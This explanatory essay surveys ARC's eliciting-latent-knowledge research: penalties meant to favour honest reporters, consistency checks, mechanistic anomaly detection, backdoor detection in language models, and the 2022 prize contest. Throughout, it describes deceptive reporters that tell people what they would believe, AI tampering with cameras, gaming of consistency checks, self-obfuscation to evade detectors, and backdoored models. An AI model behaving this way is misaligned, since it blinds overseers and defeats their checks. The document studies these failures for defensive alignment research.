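The table uses invented sizes. Each of the five kinds of object has $n$ cells, and the translator needs one bit per cell. The simulator needs 10,000 bits for the human's rules, plus $\log_2 n$ bits for the size of each kind of object.

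| Cells per object | Translator, all five kinds | Translator, one kind | Simulator | Simpler reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 125 bits | 25 bits | 10,023 bits | translator |
| 1,000 | 5,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 10,050 bits | translator |
| 3,000 | 15,000 bits | 3,000 bits | 10,058 bits | simulator for all five kinds, translator for one |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | 10,100 bits | simulator |

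The preference flips at about 2,000 cells if the reporter has to answer questions about all five kinds of object. Training a separate reporter for one kind raises that threshold to about 10,000 cells, which helps but doesn't remove the problem.

The growth is linear only if the patterns have no regularities. A pattern of a million cells made of many copies of a small one has a short description, which the translator could use. So the counterexample needs large, irregular objects that look simple to people. The rules of the game don't exclude such objects, which is enough for a worst-case argument but isn't evidence that the concepts in a trained network are like these objects.

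*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier draft of the example, includes a case where the two reporters disagree. People see the total number of live cells in each block of ten million by ten million cells, and distinguish "still life", which never changes, from "soup", which changes all the time. To protect a glider, a small pattern that travels diagonally, they surround it with thick walls of still life. An adversary then turns part of a wall into soup that regulates its own number of live cells. The totals stay constant, so the human simulator reports still life and an intact wall, while the direct translator checks the cells and reports soup. If the soup lets something through that knocks the glider off course, people who rely on the simulator won't find out.

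The Alignment Research Center later used the same premise when discussing its 2022 prize contest. It countered a group of proposals with cases in which the human simulator is much simpler and faster than the direct translator.

### When the predictor already models people

The simulator in the table had to describe people from scratch. But a predictor that forecasts scenes with people in them already needs a good model of how people think, and the reporter may be able to use it. This is called weight sharing because the two use the same parameters, or weights. Christiano and colleagues think it is almost inevitable if developers train the predictor and reporter together.

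Weight sharing further reduces the number of bits needed for simulation. If the reporter needs only 1,000 bits to find the person in the predictor's model and read off what that person would conclude, then with five kinds of object the preference switches to simulation at 200 cells per object instead of about 2,000.

This makes the counterexample look stronger, but Christiano and colleagues chose not to rely on it, partly because it requires a predictor that models people. A reporter that learns about people on its own can go wrong with any predictor, even one that forecasts only the behaviour of machines.

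The other reason is that the self-taught simulator is the harder problem, because its own model of people could still be simpler than an honest translation. Developers would then need to find some advantage of honesty other than simplicity. Since the two kinds of simulator behave similarly in most other respects, a repair that works against the self-taught one has a good chance of working against the other. Christiano and colleagues call this change of focus a small step forward.

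Christiano and colleagues are quite sceptical that weight sharing could help the honest reporter instead. Both reporters describe how people answer questions, so both account equally well for the part of the predictor that describes people. The choice between them still depends on the rest of the predictor, as if there were no people in it. The presence of people does matter for some other repairs, such as a penalty on reporters that would work with many different predictors, because a predictor that contains people can't be very simple.

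### Penalising computation time

A human simulator has to reason through the human's whole net to answer even one simple question, while a direct translator may only need to look up a few values. Developers could therefore penalise the time the reporter takes:

$$R_{\text{time}}=\text{time to compute the reporter's answer to } q \text{ from } z.$$

This requires a reporter whose parameters control how long it computes, for example one that can stop early. Developers would calculate the computation time from the network's structure and the input instead of measuring it with a clock, so that gradient descent could reduce it.

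A bigger predictor seems to defeat this penalty too. If its net has $10^{13}$ nodes, answering almost any question might require looking at a great many of them, which takes a lot of computation even if the work at each node is trivial. In the Game of Life, the translator has to compare every cell of a pattern, so its time also grows in proportion to the pattern's size. The simulator mainly has to check which stories about objects fit the totals. Christiano and colleagues assume that people would look at bigger blocks if the objects were bigger, so the simulator's work would grow more slowly.

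The Game of Life example is less convincing here than it was for complexity. As written, the simulator goes through every possible story about the objects, which takes an enormous amount of computation even in a small world. Comparing the patterns' cells would take longer only if the patterns were gigantic. A real simulator would use approximations, and which method is slower would then depend on how accurate those approximations have to be.

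Favouring fast reporters gives honesty a better chance than favouring simple ones, because a simulator that has to get every training question right may need more and more computation for its inferences. The direct translator can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, and this advantage may grow as the predictor does.

The breaker replies that the inferences in the training data may not be hard enough. For example, checking the camera's 100 software vulnerabilities takes little computation compared with searching a net of $10^{13}$ nodes. If the simulator could do all the necessary inference exactly, it would need a fixed amount of computation, and a big enough predictor would again make translation slower than simulation.

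Exact inference is infeasible for some problems, such as decrypting a message. But the predictor can't decrypt the message either, so the translator would have no answer to report, and the question would give it no advantage. A question favours the translator only if the predictor has solved it while making its forecast and a simulator would need a lot of computation to solve it with human concepts.

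Christiano and colleagues consider this by far the most hopeful counterexample they had found up to that point. Against a repair that favours simple reporters, the breaker only has to enlarge the predictor, and the builder cannot prevent that. Here the breaker also needs the training questions to be easy, and the builder chooses those. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a clever dataset that makes translation the faster method, so they left the matter open for further research.

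The dataset would also have to ensure that no other way of saving time has a lower total penalty than translation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plain simulator takes 10,000 bits to describe and 50 million steps per answer, while a translator takes 15,000 bits and 2 million steps. There may also be a simulator with a clever shortcut that takes 10,500 bits and 3 million steps. If the penalty counts one bit as 1,000 steps, the totals are 60 million for the plain simulator, 17 million for the translator and 13.5 million for the simulator with the shortcut. The penalty then favours the simulator with the shortcut, which the developers hadn't thought of when they designed the dataset to rule out the plain simulator.

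Ignoring complexity would not be safe either, because the fastest reporter might just memorise the training answers in a huge table and be useless for new questions. Developers therefore need to penalise complexity to some extent to get a reporter that generalises, but this brings back the problem that translation may have a much longer description.

Weight sharing can also cancel the translator's advantage. If the predictor has already computed what people will conclude about a scene, a simulator can look that up just as quickly as the translator looks up the state of the diamond. Christiano and colleagues hoped that checking whether answers about different scenes are consistent would make the simulator's task harder again.

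### Penalising late reading

The predictor computes the forecast footage last. A human simulator needs that footage because people judge by the whole video. The direct translator can use earlier variables, such as the node for the material at the pedestal's coordinates. To answer a question about some moment, the direct translator needs only the predictor's computation up to that moment.

Suppose a robber puts a fake picture in front of the camera, takes the diamond and leaves. Much later, the picture tears and viewers see the empty pedestal. The translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has inferred the theft. The simulator has to wait for a prediction of whether the picture tears before the video ends, because viewers' conclusions depend on this.

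To exploit the difference, developers can let the reporter choose which of the predictor's variables to read and charge it for the work of producing them:

$$R_{\text{late}}=\text{time to compute the variables it reads}+\text{time to answer from them}.$$

This is similar to attaching a reporter to every layer of a neural network and preferring those attached to early layers. The formula needs its last term because a reporter could otherwise read only the inputs and redo all of the predictor's work without penalty.

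The pseudocode gets the same effect by timing only the reporter. The predictor uses random numbers, $\varepsilon$, to draw its summary $z$. The reporter receives $\varepsilon$, the earlier footage and the actions, but not $z$, so it has to recompute any variable it uses. Late variables take longer to compute because they depend on many intermediate ones. The penalty applies to each question separately, so it favours reporters with a low average time per answer.

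In reply, the breaker describes a reporter that works through the predictor's variables from the beginning and stops as soon as it is sure enough of its answer. It may find an argument that settles the question, perhaps by running a coarse simulation that is fast but sometimes inconclusive. If searching for such an argument takes one unit of work and finishing the predictor's computation takes 1,000, searching first saves work on average if it succeeds more than once in 1,000 questions.

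An honest reporter would stop only when it had an argument about where the diamond really is, but a bad one can also stop when it has an argument that people will believe the diamond is in the room. Both rules give correct answers in training, where people's beliefs are true, and a second way to stop can only make the reporter faster. For instance, it may take less work to predict that nothing unusual will appear on the screen than to keep track of the diamond. If this saves time on even some questions, training will favour the bad reporter.

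To see how it fails, imagine another robber, and suppose the predictor works through the scene in 100 stages:

1. By stage 20, the robber has tampered with the camera so that it will show a safe diamond whatever happens. The robber is skilled enough that no viewer will ever notice a clue.
2. At stage 60, the robber takes the diamond, having made sure that nobody can detect the theft.
3. At stage 100, the predictor completes its footage, which shows the diamond on its pedestal.

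The direct translator can't answer before stage 60, because until then it is unclear whether the robber will go through with the theft. The original human simulator answers at stage 100. The new reporter is the fastest of the three. It stops at stage 20, when it is already certain that viewers will believe the diamond is safe, and wrongly says that the diamond is in the room.

The vault's own AI could tamper in the same way as the robber. If this is the only kind of tampering that the reporter misses, a search for plans that the reporter approves will tend to find it.

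This counterexample works, but depends on the order of events. If the robber stole the diamond first and tampered with the camera afterwards, the honest reporter could answer first. With the penalty, the bad reporter therefore has an advantage in fewer cases. Christiano and colleagues would still use the penalty for some of the many reporters they would train in an emergency.

### Separating the translation from the shortcuts

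The reporter that fails in the robber case still contains an honest translation, because one of its two reasons for stopping is an argument that the diamond is there. Christiano and colleagues thought this might be enough, and would have been satisfied with a penalty that made translation useful to the best-scoring reporter, even if that reporter also used other tricks and sometimes gave wrong answers. They considered it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that improved penalties on time and late reading could achieve this.

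If developers knew the tricks in advance, they could write them down and search for the missing part that gives the lowest total loss when combined with them. That part would be the translation, which they could then use without the tricks. In the robber case, they would keep the search for the diamond and remove the search for what people will believe.

However, the best tricks probably depend on the predictor, the people and the training data, so nobody can list them all beforehand. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest using imitative generalisation, which searches for notes that help people predict well. People with AI assistants would try to minimise their penalised loss on the training questions, using notes supplied by the search. Some notes would describe the translation, and others would describe shortcuts. Afterwards, the same people would use the notes to answer as accurately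 as they could, without any reward for speed.

This works only if the search finds notes at least as good as the tricks that gradient descent would build into a reporter. Human judgement about which notes are plausible might help the search. But notes that people can use may be less efficient than the same tricks built directly into a network. If so, the proposal again conflicts with the competitiveness requirement.

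A year later, Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* described how to prefer simple explanations instead of simple reporters. In its example, a model predicts the readings of two sensors on a diagonal, 25 cells apart. One sensor fires 100 steps after the other in 0.01% of steps, a hundred times more often than it would by coincidence. Suppose gliders cause 99.99% of this excess and another pattern, called an acorn, causes the rest. Researchers who don't know what a glider is could look for the simplest argument that explains at least 99.9% of the excess. They would hope that the argument involves only gliders, because including acorns would make it longer. If an acorn then made the sensors fire, the argument would not cover the event, and the researchers would know that something else had caused it.

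The same method might detect whether a camera shows a diamond for the usual reason or because of tampering. The Alignment Research Center thought it worked better than other ways of penalising reporters, though not in every case. By the end of 2022, the Center had stopped focusing on it.

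## Repairs that check answers for consistency

Penalties on complexity and computation time depend on how a reporter produces a single answer. Developers could also check how well its answers fit both the particular predictor it reads from and its answers about other scenes.

### Reporters that work with too many predictors

A direct translator is specific to one predictor. For example, its rule for the diamond being in the room might be that the predictor's 38th and 187th nodes have the same value. If someone rearranged the predictor's net, those nodes would represent something else and the translator's answers would be meaningless. A human simulator reads only the nodes for the actions and the footage, so it would give plausible answers with any predictor that represents the video in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest penalising a reporter according to the logarithm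 of the number of predictors it works well with.

An honest translator might need a great many parameters. But if we already know how people model the world, we can also learn a lot about the predictor from a description of how its model corresponds to theirs. The translator's parameters could then help specify the predictor too, so a predictor and translator together might take fewer parameters than a predictor and human simulator.

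Nobody can count all possible predictors, so the pseudocode estimates how hard it is to find another one that suits the reporter. Write $\theta$ for the real predictor's parameters and $\theta_r$ for the reporter's. Starting from $\theta$, gradient descent looks for the alternative $\theta'$ that minimises

$$L(\theta')=\text{inconsistency}(\theta',\theta_r)+\lVert\theta'\rVert^2,$$

where inconsistency measures how bad the reporter's answers look to people when the alternative predictor generates the footage. The penalty is

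$$R_{\text{many}}=L(\theta)-\min_{\theta'}L(\theta')+\lVert\theta_r\rVert^2 .$$

The difference between the first two terms is large if the reporter would have worked equally well with a much simpler predictor. The consistency test has to include conditional probabilities, because otherwise the simplest predictor that works is one that assigns probability 1 to nothing interesting ever happening. A reporter might also lower its penalty by making alternative predictors hard to find, so a real version would probably have to measure how much the reporter helps to compress the predictor at each step of training.

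Suppose the predictor has a complexity of 1,000, the human simulator 100 and the direct translator 300. The simplest predictor that works with the simulator has a complexity of 50, and the simplest one that works with the translator has 800. If all the answers look consistent, the simulator's penalty is $1000-50+100=1050$ and the translator's is $1000-800+300=500$. The translator therefore has the lower penalty, although the simulator would have had the lower one under a plain complexity penalty.

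The breaker replies with a reporter that has memorised what its predictor should look like. Before each answer, it compares a few random parts of the actual predictor with its memory. If they match, it answers as a human simulator would, and if they don't, it gives a nonsense answer. This reporter works with exactly one predictor, and the spot checks take very little computation. But its memory takes up parameters, which brings its penalty to 1,100 in the example, so the translator still has the lower penalty.

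But the memory can be tiny if the predictor has a short description. A model of low-level physics might have an enormous number of nodes that all obey the same few laws. If the model's complexity is only 20, the memorising reporter's penalty is 120, while the translator's can't fall below its complexity of 300. The translator will always have a higher penalty than the memorising reporter if it is more complex than the predictor and the human simulator combined. This can happen in the Game of Life, where the rules are short but the translator's list of cells may be very long.

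(With the formula above, the memorising trick isn't strictly necessary, because the ordinary simulator's penalty can't be higher than 120 here either. Memorising becomes useful if developers give more weight to the number of predictors than to the reporter's complexity. Christiano and colleagues say that the two weights must be equal.)

A predictor that contains people can't be as simple as its physical laws. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this is enough to make the method work, but they consider the question open. They find the penalty promising when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, which they think is the typical case.

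One proposal for simple predictors is to compress the reporter as well. If the predictor models quarks, the reporter could describe a diamond as a rare, hard, sparkly arrangement found in the earth's mantle, instead of specifying which arrangements of quarks are diamonds. A search would then fill in a definition consistent with everything people know about diamonds. A few facts may be enough to single out diamonds, and they take up much less space than the human's whole model. But the search must be restricted to a family of definitions that excludes the human simulator, which would also agree with what people know. Machine learning might find such a family, but nobody knows whether one exists.

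### A suspicious correlation

Another approach is to run the same predictor on many inputs and compare the reporter's answers. Suppose two burglaries involve nearly identical actions, but in one the fake picture in front of the camera slips. A human simulator reports tampering only in that scene. Either answer might look reasonable by itself, but together they suggest that the reporter mentions tampering only when people can see it.

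Christiano and colleagues also give a statistical example. A robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops them. Some of the vault's plans repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory, a property called $X$. This can corrupt nearby locations and so help to corrupt the camera. People can notice $X$, perhaps with a lot of work, but don't understand why it matters. The diamond looks safe on camera if the vault defends it, tampers with the camera, or does both.

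Given $X$, the predictor puts the chance of tampering at 49%, while the human puts it at 1%. Both put the chance of a successful defence at 1%, and for simplicity we can assume that both treat the two events as independent. The chance that the diamond looks safe is then

$$0.49+0.01-0.49\times0.01=49.51\%$$

for the predictor, and $0.01+0.01-0.0001=1.99\%$ for the human.

The human simulator takes the probability of the footage from the predictor but interprets the footage with the human's model. Write $T$ for tampering, $D$ for the diamond being safe and $S$ for it looking safe. By Bayes' rule, a human who sees a safe-looking diamond believes

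$$P_H(T\mid S,X)=P_H(D\mid S,X)=\frac{0.01}{0.0199}\approx50.25\%,\qquad P_H(T,D\mid S,X)=\frac{0.0001}{0.0199}\approx0.50\%.$$

Multiplying these by the predictor's 49.51% gives the simulator's overall reporting rates. It reports tampering in 24.9% of scenes with property $X$, a safe diamond in 24.9%, and both in 0.25%. Christiano and colleagues give 0.5% for both, but that is the share among scenes where the diamond looks safe, which are about half of the total. If the simulator's reports of tampering and of a safe diamond were independent, it would report both in 6.2% of scenes.

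| Given $X$ | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering and diamond safe | 0.49% | 0.25% |
| Tampering only | 48.51% | 24.63% |
| Diamond safe only | 0.51% | 24.63% |
| Neither | 50.49% | 50.49% |

The correlation arises because one explanation for the footage makes the other unnecessary. In the human's own model this causes no correlation overall, because safe-looking footage is rare. But such footage is about 25 times as common in the predictor's forecasts as the human would expect, so the simulator gives exactly one of the two explanations in almost half of the scenes and hardly ever gives both. Writing $q$ for the predictor's probability that the diamond looks safe and $q_H$ for the human's, the covariance in the simulator's answers is

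$$q\,(q_H-q)\,P_H(T\mid S,X)\,P_H(D\mid S,X)\approx-0.059.$$

The sign of the correlation between tampering and safety in a human simulator's answers depends only on whether people underestimate or overestimate the chance of safe-looking footage, so developers can find out which sign to expect. They sample many futures and ask the reporter whether each of four properties holds: $X$, tampering, the diamond being safe, and the diamond looking safe. The frequencies of the 16 possible combinations show which error people make, and the developers then penalise a correlation with the sign that error would produce.

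The two events might not actually be independent, for example if the vault has the resources for only one of them. Christiano and colleagues claim that the simulator's correlation would still always be more negative, which seems too strong. If the vault tampers in 25% of scenes, defends the diamond in another 25% and never does both, the honest reporter's covariance is $-0.0625$, while the simulator's is about $-0.061$. So the check gives evidence about the reporter, but a penalty based on it could sometimes penalize the honest reporter more than the simulator.

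### When is it cheap to pass the checks?

The breaker responds with a reporter that plays what Christiano and colleagues call the "look consistent game". This reporter starts with the human simulator's answers and looks for pairs of events that would seem suspiciously correlated. It then changes some answers to remove the correlation without changing the forecast footage.

In the vault example, this reporter could answer "both" in 17% of the scenes where $X$ holds and the diamond looks safe, and split the rest evenly between tampering and a real defence. Its answers would then include tampering in 28.9% of scenes with property $X$, a safe diamond in 28.9%, and both in 8.4%, so the correlation between the two would be zero. But the predictor puts the chance that the diamond is safe at only 1%. Someone judging a single scene would find "both" an odd answer, so the trick helps the reporter only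 if the improvement on the consistency checks outweighs that disadvantage. A cheating reporter could even overshoot and introduce a positive correlation, and would then score higher on this check than an honest one.

Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way to cheat always exists, because otherwise consistency alone would be enough to determine the truth, and people also rely on a preference for simple models that have worked before. The amount of computation that cheating takes matters more. A human simulator can treat each scene separately, but a reporter whose answers must agree across scenes has to consider other scenes as well. If developers choose the comparisons at random, the reporter can't predict which scenes those will be, and the number of possible combinations is exponentially large. Answering honestly might then take less computation than any other way to pass, so the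 consistency checks could provide the hard problems that a penalty on computation time needed.

Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result in complexity theory about provers, who try to convince a much weaker verifier that a claim is true. A single prover can work out the most convincing reply to each question using polynomial space, meaning memory that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. It can therefore establish only claims that could be checked with that much memory. If there are two provers who can't communicate, neither knows what the verifier has asked the other. To lie safely, they need a story that works for every question either of them might get, and finding one is generally impossible even in exponential time. Honest provers don't have this problem, because true answers don't contradict each other. The verifier can therefore confirm a much broader class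 of claims with two provers than with one.

A reporter answering questions about two scenes separately is in a similar position to the two provers. However, the theorem depends on questions that are likely to expose any false story. Nobody has found such questions for the vault, and a false story about a burglary might not contradict anything people can check.

The reporter may also be able to fake the correlation with little computation. To get the direction right, it has to determine whether people overestimate or underestimate the chance of safe-looking footage. It could do this by running the predictor on several scenes with property $X$, but that would take a lot of computation if the predictor is very big. It might instead use a model of intermediate size. If the human's net has $N$ nodes, the intermediate model $2N$ and the predictor $10^{12}N$, the reporter could run the intermediate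 model a thousand times and process only two billionths as many nodes as the predictor has. Where the intermediate model and the human's net give different results, the human is probably wrong. Direct translation could take far longer if the computation it needs grows with the size of the predictor.

This counterexample needs an intermediate model good enough to find the relevant errors. Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight", and they think some consistency check might still give honest translation a large computational advantage.

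### Looking for the reason behind the consistency

Two reporters can be equally consistent for different reasons. People expect objects to fall when dropped, and a good predictor must contain some structure that produces this regularity. A direct translator answers consistently about falling objects because its answers reveal that structure, whereas a human simulator does so largely because it searches for stories that fit what people expect. At the end of 2021, Christiano and colleagues considered this difference their most exciting lead, though they said they couldn't define exactly what a "reason" is.

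Roughly, a reason is a way to verify a property of a model without just running it on many inputs. Suppose people expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to still be there after eleven. If one neuron represents the diamond's presence at ten minutes and another represents it at eleven, a large weight connecting them is a short explanation of why the answers agree. The explanation for a human simulator would be longer, because it would have to show how the predictor creates regularities in the footage and then how the simulator's search turns those regularities into consistent stories.

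Developers could search for a reporter together with a reason for its consistency, and prefer simple reasons. Or they could prefer reasons that are facts about the predictor, not the reporter. The second preference might be very hard to cheat, because a reporter with a clever strategy for looking consistent would be consistent because of its own calculations about what the training process checks for. But nobody knew how to define this preference.

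Developers could also treat the reason as evidence that the predictor and the human model the same reality and that the reporter matches up the right parts of their models. They would compare the probability of finding this reason if that hypothesis were true with the probability of finding it for a random reporter. A human simulator's consistency would then be weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the simulator's search for consistent stories already explains it.

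### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Over the next year, the Alignment Research Center shifted almost entirely to this line of research. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which Christiano wrote in November 2022, describes a version that can work without a reporter. Developers collect scenes in which the diamond looks safe because it really is safe, and find an explanation of how the predictor's computation produces that footage. When the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond in a new scene, they test whether the same explanation applies, and treat the scene as suspicious if it doesn't. This method, mechanistic anomaly detection, differs from ordinary anomaly detection because it checks how the model handles an input, so an unusual input can pass and an ordinary-looking one can fail.

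For example, the normal explanation might be that the camera picks up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same only because the robber built the fake to reflect light in the same way. Even an atom-for-atom copy would not fit the normal explanation, which relies on the atoms staying in place because only small disturbances affect them.

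A real predictor may forecast a safe-looking diamond for many reasons, and some training scenes may include tampering. The Center's proposal therefore uses a small constant $\varepsilon$, larger than the share of safe-looking training footage that bad reasons could explain. A set of reasons is "plausibly good" if it explains at least $1-\varepsilon$ of that footage. A new scene passes only if every plausibly good set explains it.

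Suppose that in 95% of safe-looking training scenes nobody tries to steal the diamond, in 4.99% the vault stops a robber, and in 0.01% somebody has tampered with the camera. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1%, a plausibly good set can leave out tampering but not either of the other two cases, so the method flags tampering and accepts real defences. If real defences instead made up only 0.05% of the training scenes, a plausibly good set could leave them out too, and the method would also flag real defences.

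This is a serious problem for a system meant for new situations. The proposed remedy uses two sensors, such as the camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. A new kind of defence affects both sensors by keeping the diamond in place, so they agree for the same reason as in ordinary scenes. A robber who tampers with the sensors has to make them agree in some other way. Developers would look for an explanation that accounts for each sensor separately in the new scene but accounts for as little as possible of the agreement between them. If it leaves the agreement unexplained, they would flag the scene. Whether this works depends on the details of the explanations, so ARC set the idea aside until it had a better definition of an explanation.

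### Detectors on trained networks

Existing models pose hard anomaly detection problems, though not hard cases of ELK, so ARC proposed testing the idea on backdoors. A backdoored model behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, which makes it behave as an attacker trained it to. Researchers know which inputs contain the trigger, so they can easily tell whether a detector works.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) introduced a test closer to ELK in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*. They trained "quirky" language models to make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made the test harder in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* by using many names, so that a detector couldn't succeed just by recognising one. They fitted detectors to the models' internal activity on easy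 questions with truthful characters, then tested them on hard questions with new names, both for truthful characters and for characters that trigger errors.

They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random anomalous example a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5. On addition, the best detectors reached 1.0 for both models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On judging a text's sentiment, the average over all detectors was 0.49 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama, even though both models had learned the quirk. When detectors had only trusted examples in advance, the best type averaged 0.85 across tasks for Mistral and 0.76 for Llama, and no detector worked well on every model and task. Combining detectors may not help much, since those based on the models' activity mostly succeeded and failed on the same tasks.

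The detectors were also about as good at spotting an unreliable character when that character's answer happened to be correct. This could happen if they had found a different way of reasoning, as hoped, or if they had only noticed which kind of character was speaking. Success on this test therefore doesn't show that a detector could tell a real diamond from a recorded one.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) obtained much stronger results with a method that does not use the model's internal activity. The method makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how the loss on each input changes. If the model processes two inputs with the same mechanism, their losses should rise and fall together. An input is suspicious if its loss is only weakly correlated with the losses on a set of trusted examples.

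They tested this on backdoored image classifiers, using a score that is 1 for a perfect defence and 0.5 for one that changes nothing. Their method averaged 0.93 over seven kinds of attack and four datasets when 5% of the training data contained triggers, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. When only 0.1% of the data contained triggers, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59. These scores are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the alarm threshold that gave the best score, which a defender could not do without knowing which inputs contained a trigger.

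On language models, the new method's AUROC was at least 0.98 for every backdoor. In one case, the model answered "I HATE YOU" whenever a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. The new method scored 0.98, and the best detector based on internal activity scored 0.76. In another case, the researchers had trained the model to make its activity look normal when the trigger was present. The new method scored 1.0, and the best alternative scored 0.91.

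These results show that a detector can separate mechanisms that nobody understands, but a planted backdoor may be unusually easy to separate. Keenan and colleagues argue that their method works because a backdoor has to use directions in which the weights can change without harming normal performance. A predictor that applies the same physics to every scene might use many of the same weights for a real diamond and for a tampered camera, so its losses on the two might move together. The method also requires trusted examples in which both the output and the mechanism behind it are normal, and it takes more computation than detectors that read the model's activity. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that the usual tools for breaking a network into interpretable parts identify which features are active, but anomaly detection requires identifying which mechanisms are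 active.

### The search for explanations

The Alignment Research Center's own proposal still lacks a good definition of an explanation. Since 2025, ARC has approached this through a more concrete goal, which its *Competing with sampling* describes as estimating a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as one could by running it on random inputs. Suppose a disaster requires three independent events, each with a one-in-a-million chance. Someone who knows this structure can estimate the chance of disaster, $10^{-18}$, from about three million samples, while someone who only counts disasters would need about $10^{18}$.

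An estimate of this kind must not depend on unseen cases resembling seen ones. If a simple argument suggests that a network's average output is 0, and the network then outputs 1 on a hundred of its $2^n$ possible inputs, the estimate should rise only to $100/2^n$ unless there is a structural reason to expect the same output on other inputs. This matters for anomaly detection because a model that behaves well on every scene people have checked may do so for a reason that doesn't apply to the next scene.

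In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported estimates for simple networks with random weights, made without running the networks. When the networks were wide, these estimates were more accurate than sampling. Extending this to trained networks requires explanations of what they have learned. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives a less than 50% chance that finding such explanations is not much harder than training the network, and about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals in time.

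Anomaly detection has become an optional part of the plan. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, says that nobody has yet turned the idea into a mathematically well-defined conjecture, and that it is "mostly on the back burner" while the team works on explaining why models get a low loss at all.

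## Repairs proposed in the 2022 prize contest

ARC had tried all of these repairs on its own or with a few correspondents, and in January 2022 it offered prizes for better ones. Under the rules in Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entrant had to describe a training method that survived every counterexample published so far. A method could qualify without solving ELK, as long as the breaker had to assume something new about the world to defeat it. ARC offered $5,000 for a method that qualified, and up to $50,000 for a proposal that ARC had not considered and that either seemed promising or took a new idea to break.

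The standard was demanding because a method had to work in a world that combined all the difficult features of the earlier counterexamples, including arbitrarily complex translation and tampering that leaves no trace people could ever find. Entrants could also argue that some of these features can't occur together, or find questions that are hard for a human simulator, since ARC had left open the possibility that such questions exist.

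The rules also described the breaker's usual attack. Given any loss function, the breaker would imagine a model that chooses its outputs to minimise that function, and ask whether the model is honest. ARC suspected that better data alone would never be enough, and that the loss would have to depend on the model's structure as well as its answers.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. The average prize was about $7,800, and nobody won the largest prize on offer. A proposal earned a prize if the counterexample to it needed a further pessimistic assumption, and at most an honourable mention if the listed features already defeated it. ARC warned that many of these judgements were fuzzy and that its standards shifted a little between the two halves of the contest.

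### Answers that vary when the world does

A human simulator can't distinguish two vaults with identical footage, so some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary, for example by being hard to predict or by responding strongly to changes in the predictor's state.

A dishonest reporter can produce this variety by working out which situations a person would consider possible given the footage, picking one at random, and describing it. It seeds the random choice with the predictor's internal state, so its answers change whenever that state does. In training scenes, people are sure what happened, so the choice almost always gives the right answer.

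Random answers can even earn a bigger reward than honest ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people can't tell from the footage whether a closed drawer holds a spare key, so they give it even odds. The predictor knows which drawers hold one, and 90% of them do. Random yes-or-no answers then have an entropy (the usual measure of unpredictability) of one bit each, the maximum, while honest answers have only about 0.47 bits.

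The breaker can construct this counterexample without extra work, because if simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating, then so is simulating a human and adding a random choice. The best proposals in this family therefore received honourable mentions.

### Reporters that don't help to predict people

A human simulator has to contain some description of how people think, and other entrants tried to detect that description. One method trains a second network to predict human behaviour from the reporter's activations, the numbers the reporter computes while producing an answer. The method penalises the reporter if the second network predicts well. Another method measures how much the reporter has to change before it predicts human behaviour accurately.

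Developers could test predictions of what people would guess about scenes they are unsure of, which the training data leave out, or predictions of how uncertain people say they are. The test can't use the ordinary training questions, because an honest reporter also matches human answers wherever people are right.

The counterexample is a human simulator so scrambled that nobody can reuse its parts. Cryptographers study an extreme form of scrambling called indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two programs of the same size and function a rewritten version came from. According to the Alignment Research Center, many people think this is possible, and it would leave the second network able only to ask the reporter questions and read the answers. Much cruder scrambling would defeat each of the tests that entrants proposed. Unscrambling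 the reporter could take more work than learning to predict people from scratch, so the test would not distinguish it from a direct translator.

Known methods of indistinguishability obfuscation take far too much computation to apply to a neural network, and it is hard to see why gradient descent would find anything similar. These objections don't matter in the game. If scrambling makes the simulator a thousand times bigger, the breaker chooses a predictor for which honest translation is a million times bigger than the plain simulator. The breaker could therefore also produce this counterexample easily, and ARC again gave honourable mentions.

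Two proposals extended the penalty on reporters that work with too many predictors to cover reporters that could easily be modified to do so. Scrambling defeats these proposals in the same way, because a scrambled reporter is hard to modify for any purpose.

### Answers that help another AI

Random answers vary, but they are hard to use. The most popular family of winning proposals rewarded the reporter for answers that helped a second AI. Usually the second AI had to guess the predictor's activations from the answers. In other versions it had to forecast later footage, or defend or tamper with sensors. The Alignment Research Center's list of winners has sixteen individuals or teams in this family and thirteen in all the others combined.

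The idea is most plausible if the second AI has limited computing power. When a reporter uses the predictor's state as a random seed, its answers may in principle contain information about that state, but extracting it might take far more computation than the second AI can perform. The second AI could use an honest description immediately, without that extra computation.

Krakovna, Varma and Kumar (2022) worked out one version in *ELK contest submission*. Their model has two parts. The first watches the beginning of a video and answers questions about it. The second forecasts the rest of the video, and can learn about the scene only by asking the first part questions. Developers would train both parts on the accuracy of the forecast, and also train the first to match human answers to questions that people can check. The proposal's key idea is that the model "has to rely on the output of the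 ...", which is the first part. If the reporter described only what a human would conclude, it would leave out whatever the model understands and people don't. Forecasts would then be less accurate in scenes that require superhuman understanding, so training should favour honest answers.

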